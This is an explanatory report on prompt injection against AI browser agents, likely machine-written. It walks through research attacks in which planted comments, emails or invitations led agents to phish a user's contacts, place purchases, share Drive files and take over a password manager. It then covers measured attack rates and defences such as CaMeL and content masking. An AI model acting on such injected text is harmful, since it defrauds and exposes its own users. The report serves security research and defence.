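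The table shows what an attacker can make these products do, but not how often such attacks succeed, because Zenity does not report how many attempts it made. Its researchers also worked for days on a single obstacle, changing their text until the agent complied. A criminal could do the same, but that would not show how often a typical planted comment works. Estimating how often users come to harm would also require knowing how many agents read hostile text in ordinary use. Unit 42, Google and others searched live websites and found planted text aimed at payments, but no confirmed victim.

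Counts of recorded incidents do not fill this gap, because some of the incidents are only demonstrations. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) is an AI-written entry about the talk in the public incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It describes the WhatsApp messages as a proof of concept but also treats them as harm that users had already suffered.

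### Messages from the user's own account

In the WhatsApp attack, the user asks Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post links to the attacker's site, which presents extra tasks as part of the sign-up. Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, reports that Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the user's signed-in session, read her contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

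Each contact receives the message from a person they know, an advantage that stolen data would not give the attacker. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) describes a version in which the message invited the contacts to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread from one user's agent to the next.

Atlas had several protections against this. One examined pages for signs of an attack, another looked for injected instructions, and a third judged whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. The agent's standing instructions also required it to ask before sending a message. Zenity got past all of them. Each relied on a model's judgement about text, and the attacker could keep changing the text until the model judged it differently.

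### Purchases

Zenity used a similar comment on X to send Atlas's agent to Amazon, where it filled the user's basket and replaced her delivery address with the attacker's. The agent did not place the order, because OpenAI had written a limit into Atlas's code that prevented it from pressing the final button. The researchers tried for a couple of days but could not get past the limit.

So they had Atlas open a chat with Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, and ask it to place the order. Rufus can buy what is in a customer's basket, and it placed the order. Nobody had tampered with Rufus. Like Hossen's test server, it received a request from inside the customer's signed-in session and could not detect that the customer had not made it.

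The limit in the code worked as written but did not prevent the purchase, because it covered only one button and the shop had another way to buy. A spending limit at the bank or the shop would have covered both. Restricting the agent's access to Amazon during a newsletter sign-up would have stopped the attack earlier.

Accounts differ on what Rufus bought. SC Media (2026) reported that Atlas ordered something cheap and persuaded Rufus to swap it for an Xbox. In Zenity's own account, the order was for a tablet, which Rufus wrongly called an Xbox in its reply.

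An older test shows that an agent can make a bad purchase without any injected instructions. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused or left the checkout to the user. In others it filled in the user's saved address and card details and completed the order without asking. The user had authorised the purchase, so a check that compared only the product with the request would have passed the order, even though Comet had misidentified the seller.

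### Access that remains afterwards

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser extension that starts with an email containing hidden text. When the user asks Claude to summarise her recent messages, the text leads it to run the attacker's code in her browser, using a built-in tool for working with web pages. The code then gives the attacker's account permission to edit every file in her Google Drive.

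Zenity contrasts this with its theft of the same user's email, which captured the inbox at one moment. The Drive permissions let the attacker return to see new versions of each file. Zenity reports that these permissions remain even if the user changes her password, ends all sessions and resets two-factor authentication. Those steps don't change who a file is shared with, so she has to find and remove the attacker's account herself.

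Zenity calls its attacks "zero-click", meaning that the user does nothing beyond giving the agent an ordinary task. In Claude's more cautious mode, however, the user must also approve a plan listing the sites Claude intends to use. In Zenity's account of the Drive attack in this mode, the hidden text added Drive to that list, and the attack went ahead once the user had approved the plan.

The attack on Comet gave the attacker access to the user's password manager, 1Password. 1Password normally protects an account with both a password and a long Secret Key, which a new device must supply. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, this did not help because, with the default settings that the researchers saw, 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website. When the user asked Comet to handle a meeting invitation,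 text further down in the invitation led the browser to that website.

Zenity demonstrated two outcomes. In the milder one, Comet opened a stored entry, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker in a web address. In the other, it changed the password of the 1Password account itself and sent the attacker the new login details, including the Secret Key. The attacker could then sign in from another device, and the user no longer knew her password. In both cases, Comet gave her an ordinary reply about the meeting.

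A second login check on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in after the password change, but it would not have protected the stored entries, because Comet read those in a session that was already open.

### How the vendors responded

Of the five vendors, only Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported, according to SC Media, and it paid the researchers $1,000. The other four variously replied that they could not reproduce a flaw, did not consider it worth fixing or already knew about it. Zenity's *ai agent security black hat recap* (2026) similarly reports that some vendors patched quickly and others treated the behaviour as intended.

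Anthropic received Zenity's first report in December 2025 and closed it a month later as "informative", a label for findings that a company notes but does not treat as flaws to fix. The service that handles Anthropic's reports closed a second one, which included the account takeovers, as a duplicate. Zenity wrote in August that the risks remained.

Accounts of OpenAI's response conflict. Zenity reported the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks in January 2026 and wrote in August that there was no patch, because the product is designed to read pages and act on them. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026) also reported the flaws as unpatched. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by The Indian Express, said the company had updated Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections covered the browser features of the new ChatGPT app. These accounts may both be true if the update made the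 attacks harder but not impossible. Zenity's post doesn't say when it last tested the attacks, so it is unclear from the post whether the update stopped them.

Perplexity acted on both Comet findings. Zenity (2026) announced in March that the company had fixed the underlying problem in the browser before publication. Perplexity made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let companies switch it off on chosen sites. It also blocked the agent from opening files on the user's computer, an ability that an earlier attack had exploited. Zenity then bypassed the file block twice, each time by writing the file's address slightly differently.

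1Password considered Comet at fault, but it added settings that turn off automatic sign-in to its website and make the extension ask before filling in a password. Zenity believes the two settings together would have prevented the attack. Both were off by default, so they protect only users who turn them on.

The press also disagreed about which browser resisted the attacks best. SC Media singled out Chrome with Gemini, reporting that the researchers could not get it to interfere with the user's local files and struggled to send it to a hostile address. Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested, as The Indian Express also reported. Zenity's overview undercuts the praise for Gemini by describing an attack in which the agent reached Jupyter, a programming tool running on the user's own machine, and gave the attacker control of the computer. The two verdicts partly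 concern different things, since Atlas had the most protections when Zenity attacked it and Google did the most to repair its product afterwards. Atlas closed four days after the talk, and Zenity has not published a test of Gemini in Chrome since Google's fixes.

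## How well models resist injected instructions

The attacks described so far work only if a model acts on a stranger's text. Vendors try to prevent this by training the model to ignore instructions in pages, marking untrusted text, scanning pages and actions with separate classifiers, and searching automatically for new attacks to train against. Anthropic, which publishes the most detailed figures, found that attacks succeeded much less often against its summer 2026 models than against those from early 2026. Success rates depend heavily on who is attacking and how long they keep trying.

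### Training and marking

To train a model to resist injected instructions, a developer takes ordinary tasks, such as sorting an inbox, and plants a hostile instruction in the material the model will read. The model attempts each task many times, and a program rewards the attempts that finish the task without following the planted instruction. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Over many tasks, the model learns to give the vendor's and the user's instructions priority over text from a page.

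Training makes a model tend to ignore injected instructions, but no code enforces that behavior. The developer can only estimate how strong the tendency is by testing, and an attack unlike the training examples may still work. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), agents hardened with standard methods can also learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's task as well as the attack.

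A model can rank its sources only if it can tell them apart, so harnesses mark untrusted text. They may put it between special markers, insert a rare character between its words, or encode it so it no longer looks like ordinary writing. If the markers are predictable, an attacker can type the closing marker in a comment and continue as if the user had written the text after it. Using random markers for each page prevents this, because the attacker cannot guess them.

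Even random markers work only if the model respects them, and they can't distinguish a shop's honest instruction from a dishonest one, since both come from the page.

### Classifiers for pages and actions

A classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that sorts text or actions into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's tests and was released with it on 24 July, describes two kinds. Probes check each page or other result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that checks the model's chosen action and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

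An attacker therefore has to get hostile text past the probes and then a harmful action past the second check. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. Anthropic designed them to fail independently, but a convincing story could fool both, for example by making a harmful step look like part of the user's task. Zenity got past several layered checks in Atlas.

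Classifiers also make mistakes on harmless pages. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including the information the agent needed from it. In one test that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a specially trained model did, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

### Searching for attacks to train on

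Developers need many attacks for training and testing. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a closed copy of the web that the Chrome team built for this purpose. When the agent requests an ordinary address such as YouTube's, the test system intercepts the request and returns an imitation of the site. Engineers can plant instructions in its text, images or accessibility labels. A security engineer can test a few dozen attacks a day by hand, while the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants per engineer, according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026).

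Test pages have to look real because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Google's engineers first selected each attack through an extra parameter in the page's address, but models often noticed it. The engineers then moved the selection into a part of the web request that the agent does not see.

A large number of attacks may rely on only a few ideas. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

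The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three attacks it had not seen. The most successful worked on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 of 40 against the model trained on the other. The eight-task difference could be partly chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. They explain that once a tool finds one working trick, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it keeps rewording it.

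PIPETTE is a training system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks worked on them before the training. The trained Qwen3-4B did slightly better than the original on tasks without an attack, so its resistance did not come from refusing to work.

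### Anthropic's figures in 2026

Anthropic's tests measure attack success by attempt and by scenario. An attempt is one run of the agent against one attack. A scenario is a task in a particular environment, and it counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. The share of broken scenarios can therefore be high even when few attempts succeed.

Injected instructions often succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, where the model looks at a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. In February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for this test, so they are probably shares of scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts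 against the same model succeeded.

Per-attempt rates on computer use then fell to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5, again without safeguards. Browsing agents followed a less regular path. For the browser test, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, with attacks that professional testers had written. Each scenario had ten attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeated the test with 110 scenarios instead of 129. All the results below are for models that reasoned in writing before acting, a setting called thinking:

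| Model | Card | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
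| Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The often-quoted result of zero broken scenarios for Opus 5 was measured with auto mode on. Without it, attackers broke 11 scenarios. Auto mode also reduced the broken scenarios for Opus 4.8 from 81 to one, so auto mode's classifiers could provide most of the protection in this test even when the model was weak.

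Cowork always runs the probes, even when the user has not turned on auto mode. The table leaves out this setup. Anthropic tested the browser only with both probes and auto mode or with neither, so it is unknown how much probes alone protect a browsing agent.

A good score on other tests did not guarantee a good score in the browser. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by Gray Swan, a security company, but it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser test. Without safeguards, attacks on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded in only 1 of 148 browser scenarios, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that model's card. The sets of scenarios differ, so the increase from 1 to Mythos 5's 71 may reflect harder attacks more than a weaker model.

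Some figures changed after Gray Swan discovered that several runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. For Opus 5 on computer use without thinking, the July card reported that 0.39% of attack attempts succeeded. The September card, which used the correct setting, reported 3.57%.

### Why repeated attempts do not simply add up

If every attempt had the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

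1 − (1 − p)^k.

The published multi-attempt rates are all lower than this formula predicts:

| Test, without injection safeguards | p | k | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, browser, July | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

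The gap arises because p is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose an attack always works in half the scenarios and never works in the rest. Then p is 50%, and the formula predicts that five attempts will break 97% of scenarios. But any number of attempts will break only 50%.

Opus 5's browser results come close to this pattern. Attacks succeeded in 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times, and all the successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, more than four in ten attempts succeeded on average.

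An agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. An attacker who finds a text that works can likewise expect it to keep working on the same kind of task, so the average of 3.70% describes neither situation well.

The formula also assumes that attempts do not improve. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, which raises the true rate.

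### What zero out of 129 allows

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If an attacker could break a share q of all scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of finding no broken scenario among 129 independent ones would be (1 − q)^129. This equals 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

At 95% confidence, Anthropic's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but the results without safeguards were clustered, so the attempts are not independent.

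Even 2.3% is meaningful only if the scenarios are a random sample of those users face, and Anthropic chose them deliberately. In some ways they are harder than ordinary browsing, because professionals wrote the attacks and Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the hostile text. On a real page, a hostile comment may be buried under others.

In another way, the test is easier than a determined attack, because nobody kept rewriting the text until it got past Opus 5 with auto mode. Anthropic called the browser test adaptive in July, but explained in September that testers had first developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. The 2.3% limit therefore does not cover an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until it works.

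### A stronger attacker

In tests reported in Anthropic's September system card, Opus 5's measured resistance to injected instructions depended heavily on the attacker. The tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. In 40 coding scenarios, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same scenarios, the new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

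Probes reduced the new attacker's success rate to 18.21% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios. Among models without probes, Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 19.47%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it, and 200 attempts would give a real service time to notice the attack. The test also used coding agents, which have different tools from browser agents. But the result is strong evidence that a low success rate for one attacker is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

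Fable 5.1 seemed to do better, with a rate of 56.87%, but that rate comes entirely from attacks on an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests pass some of Fable's work to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not quite fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers may have sent it the most attack-like requests.

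The same thing happened in the browser test, where 20 of the 29 successful attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5, which takes over for biology. A protection against misuse by customers had thus exposed some customers to injections that the newer model might have resisted. Anthropic rated all these scenarios low in severity and was working on the problem.

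### Newer models and other vendors

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests. But these blocks fell by about 60% in early testing, so an attacker should reach the weaker model less often.

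Both 5.2 models also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack rate will be too low. This probably doesn't explain the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because Opus 5 expressed such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8.

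Other vendors' figures are harder to compare. In February, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without separating browsing from other uses or showing the effect of repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute rates.

OpenAI later published results for GPT-5.6 that showed few failures when the attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that a newer model was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. The indirect score matters more for a browsing agent, and it implies that nearly 3% of the indirect attacks in that test succeeded. This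 score is not comparable with Anthropic's browser rates, because the attacks and tasks differ.

Outside testers offer a better basis for comparison, since they run the same attacks on several vendors' models. In Gray Swan's September results, which Anthropic published, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The test covered coding, tool use and computer use. Fable 5.1 was least resistant in computer use, the closest of the three to browsing, where the attacker's chance was 4.1%.

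Opus 5's chance was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in the later card. Between the two cards, Gray Swan's set grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The later test also included the fallback to older models.

A second outside test gave a different ranking. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds:

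| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models overlap, so their order could be chance. The larger differences are more reliable, and Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both outside tests. PromptArmor did not include GPT-6.2 or use browsing tasks, but its results show that the newest models still follow some injected instructions when an outsider writes the attacks.

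### Why outside attacks still succeed

Zenity took over five commercial products, LayerX's puzzle game worked on all six products the company tested, and *LoginTrap* got most agents to fill in a fake login form. Several differences between the tests explain much of the gap between these results and the near-zero attack success rates found elsewhere.

Many of the demonstrations involved older models. LayerX and Zenity had both reported attacks to Anthropic by the end of January 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, shortly before Opus 5 came out. Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

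A model's age does not fully explain how well it resists injected instructions. By mid-September, Willison had noted an attack that broke auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while it was running Opus 5.

Other products account for some of the rest. Atlas, Comet and Gemini in Chrome ran other companies' models or had other safeguards, so Anthropic's figures don't show how well they resist injected instructions. Even users of Anthropic's products may have an older model or may not have turned on auto mode.

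How well a model resists an attack also depends on the attacker's goal, and a model that is good at ignoring injected instructions can still be poor at recognising a false login page. Anthropic's browser test measures whether planted text makes the agent do what the attacker wanted in that scenario, but it may not include every way of deceiving an agent about the user's own task. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in that test without safeguards. When told to sign in, however, it gave account details to about a fifth of the false login pages in *CredLeakBench*.

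The measurements best support persistence as the explanation. Zenity's researchers spent days on a single obstacle, and the stronger version of Shade shows how much extra effort can raise the success rate against an unchanged model. An ordinary criminal may not make that effort for one victim, but it becomes worthwhile when one text can reach many agents.

### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In August 2025, Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

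Language models remain vulnerable to injected instructions because they don't separate commands from data. Programmers ended most injection attacks on databases by sending the two separately, so the database never treats data as a command. Training and classifiers make successful attacks on models rarer, but neither guarantees that every attack will fail.

The opposing case, made in a headline in The Decoder, is that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. Supporters can point out that the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to none within two model generations and one set of safeguards. They can also note that a real attacker does not know the user's task, rarely gets ten clean attempts, and risks discovery with each one. Security engineers accept small risks elsewhere. Email filters, for example, are useful even though some phishing gets through.

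The practical case is reasonable for a single user who meets a crude injection while running the newest model with every safeguard on, but it is weaker for attacks at scale. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If an email succeeded at that rate and reached a million people who use such an agent, it would affect about 1,000 of them. The clustering in Opus 5's results suggests that the number would vary widely, with most emails affecting nobody and a few affecting many people.

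Both positions can be true if they use "solved" differently. OpenAI's concession is about whether resistance can be guaranteed, while the optimistic reading is about how often attacks succeed now. Anthropic's evidence supports a large drop in how often attacks succeed, but it cannot establish a guarantee. A stronger test would let outsiders attack the complete product with auto mode on and keep adapting their attacks. Anthropic has run live competitions of this kind for earlier models, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

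## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Training and classifiers make a model less likely to obey the comment under the news article, but a patient attacker may still find wording that works. Other defences assume that any model may obey hostile text it reads, so they aim to keep that text from ever reaching the model that chooses the agent's actions.

### One model plans and another reads

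In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as one for sending email. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. A controller written in ordinary code passes work between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model outputs instructions for the controller to fetch the email, store it in a variable called $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show the user $VAR2. The privileged model receives the variables' names but never their contents. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, only the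 quarantined model processes it, and that model cannot delete anything.

Willison allowed the quarantined model to send an answer back to the privileged model only if the answer must come from a fixed list of categories, because code can check that the answer is on the list.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the user directly, for example by asking her to paste scrambled text that contains her private data into a form on the attacker's site.

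### CaMeL: the request as a program

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in the two-model design, described in Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

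The researchers' system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program is roughly:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
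```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary code, runs the program line by line and tags each value with its source and who may read it. It records that the address came from the email, which means an outsider may have chosen it. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow mail to addresses the user already trusts and require her approval for any other.

This way of tracking data avoids a weakness in SOPGuard, which sometimes has to use a model to identify which pages a sentence came from. In CaMeL, the quarantined model's output inherits the tags of everything the model read, so an attacker can't remove a tag by having the model paraphrase the text.

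CaMeL's protection depends on its policies, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. Strict policies also produce many requests for approval. The DeepMind researchers who built CaMeL say it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, but Willison considered it the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI.

### Why web pages defeat this design

CaMeL's planner can call a function named "send email" without seeing the mailbox, because the name makes clear what the function does. A browser action has no fixed meaning. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at the same position can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. Many buttons also appear only after an earlier click. The agent therefore has to look at the page to know what its buttons do, which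 exposes it to untrusted text in reviews, comments and advertisements.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a privileged model write the whole plan in advance without seeing the screen, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner. While the plan runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is there or where to click. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a test with named tools.

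The defence made the agent much less capable. Foerster and colleagues report that with the defence, the agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They tested it on 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, and counted a task as solved if any of five plans worked. A single plan solved 28% of the tasks. To get the higher rate in practice, a user would need some way to tell which of the five plans would work.

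A fixed plan also doesn't control what a click lands on. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. Their agent's plans routinely included a step to close any cookie notice, so the quarantined model reported the advertisement's position, and the agent clicked it and was taken to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps the plan already contains. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack for some kinds of advertisement but not others. A second model, used as a check, had trouble telling fake notices from real ones.

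### Named operations for each site

Piet and colleagues would instead give the agent a set of named operations for each website, such as searching a shop's products or posting a reply. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, called Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Its model reads descriptions of the operations, writes a program and tests it on invented responses. Separate software runs the program on the live site only after this testing. If the run fails, the model receives an error message without website content and can revise the program up to three times.

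Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks across four websites. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks. An ordinary agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. Baya therefore gained security without losing ability, probably because a model finds it easier to write one program from clear operations than to choose every click.

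In the security test, none of the 84 planted attacks moved Baya towards the attacker's goal. The two ordinary agents took some step towards it at reported rates of 16.2% and 25.5%, but they completed an attack in only one of the six combinations of model and website, at a rate of 5.6%. The practical gain on this test was therefore much smaller than the main figures suggest.

Baya took about five and a half minutes and $0.70 per task, compared with a minute and a half and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with the same operations. These figures exclude building the operations, which is the largest cost. Chow and colleagues built them by hand for each site because the interfaces that sites publish for programs are incomplete. The forum's interface supported only a third of the forum tasks. A model could build the operations instead, but it would have to explore live pages, where a planted comment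 might corrupt an operation that every later task would rely on.

The user's request must also settle the steps in advance, so Baya cannot open an email from the user's boss and do whatever it says. Piet and colleagues classified 860 tasks from WebArena, a common benchmark, and found no tasks like this. They judged that 81% needed no language model once the program was running. However, they assumed that every site had a complete set of operations, and benchmark tasks are usually better defined than what people ask for.

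### Untrusted Content Masking

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, let the agent look at the live page but hide the parts that strangers wrote. Suppose the user wants to know how many of the comments under the news article praise it. The system works as follows:

1. The newspaper marks the elements whose content it can't vouch for, such as comments and commenters' names.
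2. As the page loads, code replaces each marked element with a placeholder, such as "id: comment:3". The agent still sees the article, the menus, the buttons and the position of each comment.
3. The agent chooses a placeholder, writes a question about it, such as whether the comment praises the article, and sets the type of answer. The permitted types are yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list.
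4. An isolated model reads that comment and the question.
5. Code passes the answer to the agent only if it fits the type. The isolated model's reasoning stays behind.
6. The agent repeats this for the other comments and counts the results.

An instruction in a comment to open the mailbox may influence the isolated model, but the model can only answer yes or no or choose from a list. The agent may ask at most five questions about an element and offer at most ten options in a list. Five answers chosen from ten options each give 10⁵ combinations, or about 17 bits, roughly two characters of text.

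The article itself stays visible because the newspaper vouches for it. Nikolić and colleagues therefore do not count everything written by someone other than the user or the agent's vendor as "untrusted".

#### Results and cost

The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a mailbox and a shop, and wrote 100 tasks for them. Half the tasks required information from masked regions. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, possibly because the agent had less clutter to process.

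The agent had more trouble with real software. On GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, it could not complete four of the 41 kinds of task. For example, it could not name the person who had contributed most to a project, because a name doesn't fit any of the permitted types. It completed all four when it could receive free text that the user had approved.

Chow and colleagues ran the masking system on their own larger set of GitLab tasks, where it completed 75.3% and Baya completed 92.9%. The masking system cost about $4 and took nearly eight minutes per task, while their own browser-only agent cost $0.16 on average. This gap is much larger than the overhead of at most 1.84 times that Nikolić and colleagues measured, because they added masking to one particular agent that was already more expensive than Chow's. Chow's agent also works differently from the masking agent,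 which could take four times as many steps.

For the security test, Nikolić and colleagues strengthened 12 attacks from the WASP benchmark and aimed them at an agent using Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence and 8% with a warning in the prompt. None succeeded with masking, because the agent never received the attacker's text, but this protection depends on every label being correct.

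#### Getting the labels right

The researchers also left one element unmasked, the issue description that contained the attack. The attack's success rate rose from zero to 6%, with a margin of error of 5 points. They suggest that the prompt's remaining warnings about web content kept the rate that low, so with one label missing, the system no longer guaranteed protection and was roughly as safe as one that relied on warnings.

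Site owners are well placed to provide labels, since they know which parts of their pages display users' posts. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules per site for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. But few sites label anything for agents today, so the researchers also tried having a model write the rules. To stop hostile text from influencing the model, they first removed all the text from the page's code, leaving only its structure. The model had to infer from names and layout where users' posts would appear.

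| Site | Groups of elements correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

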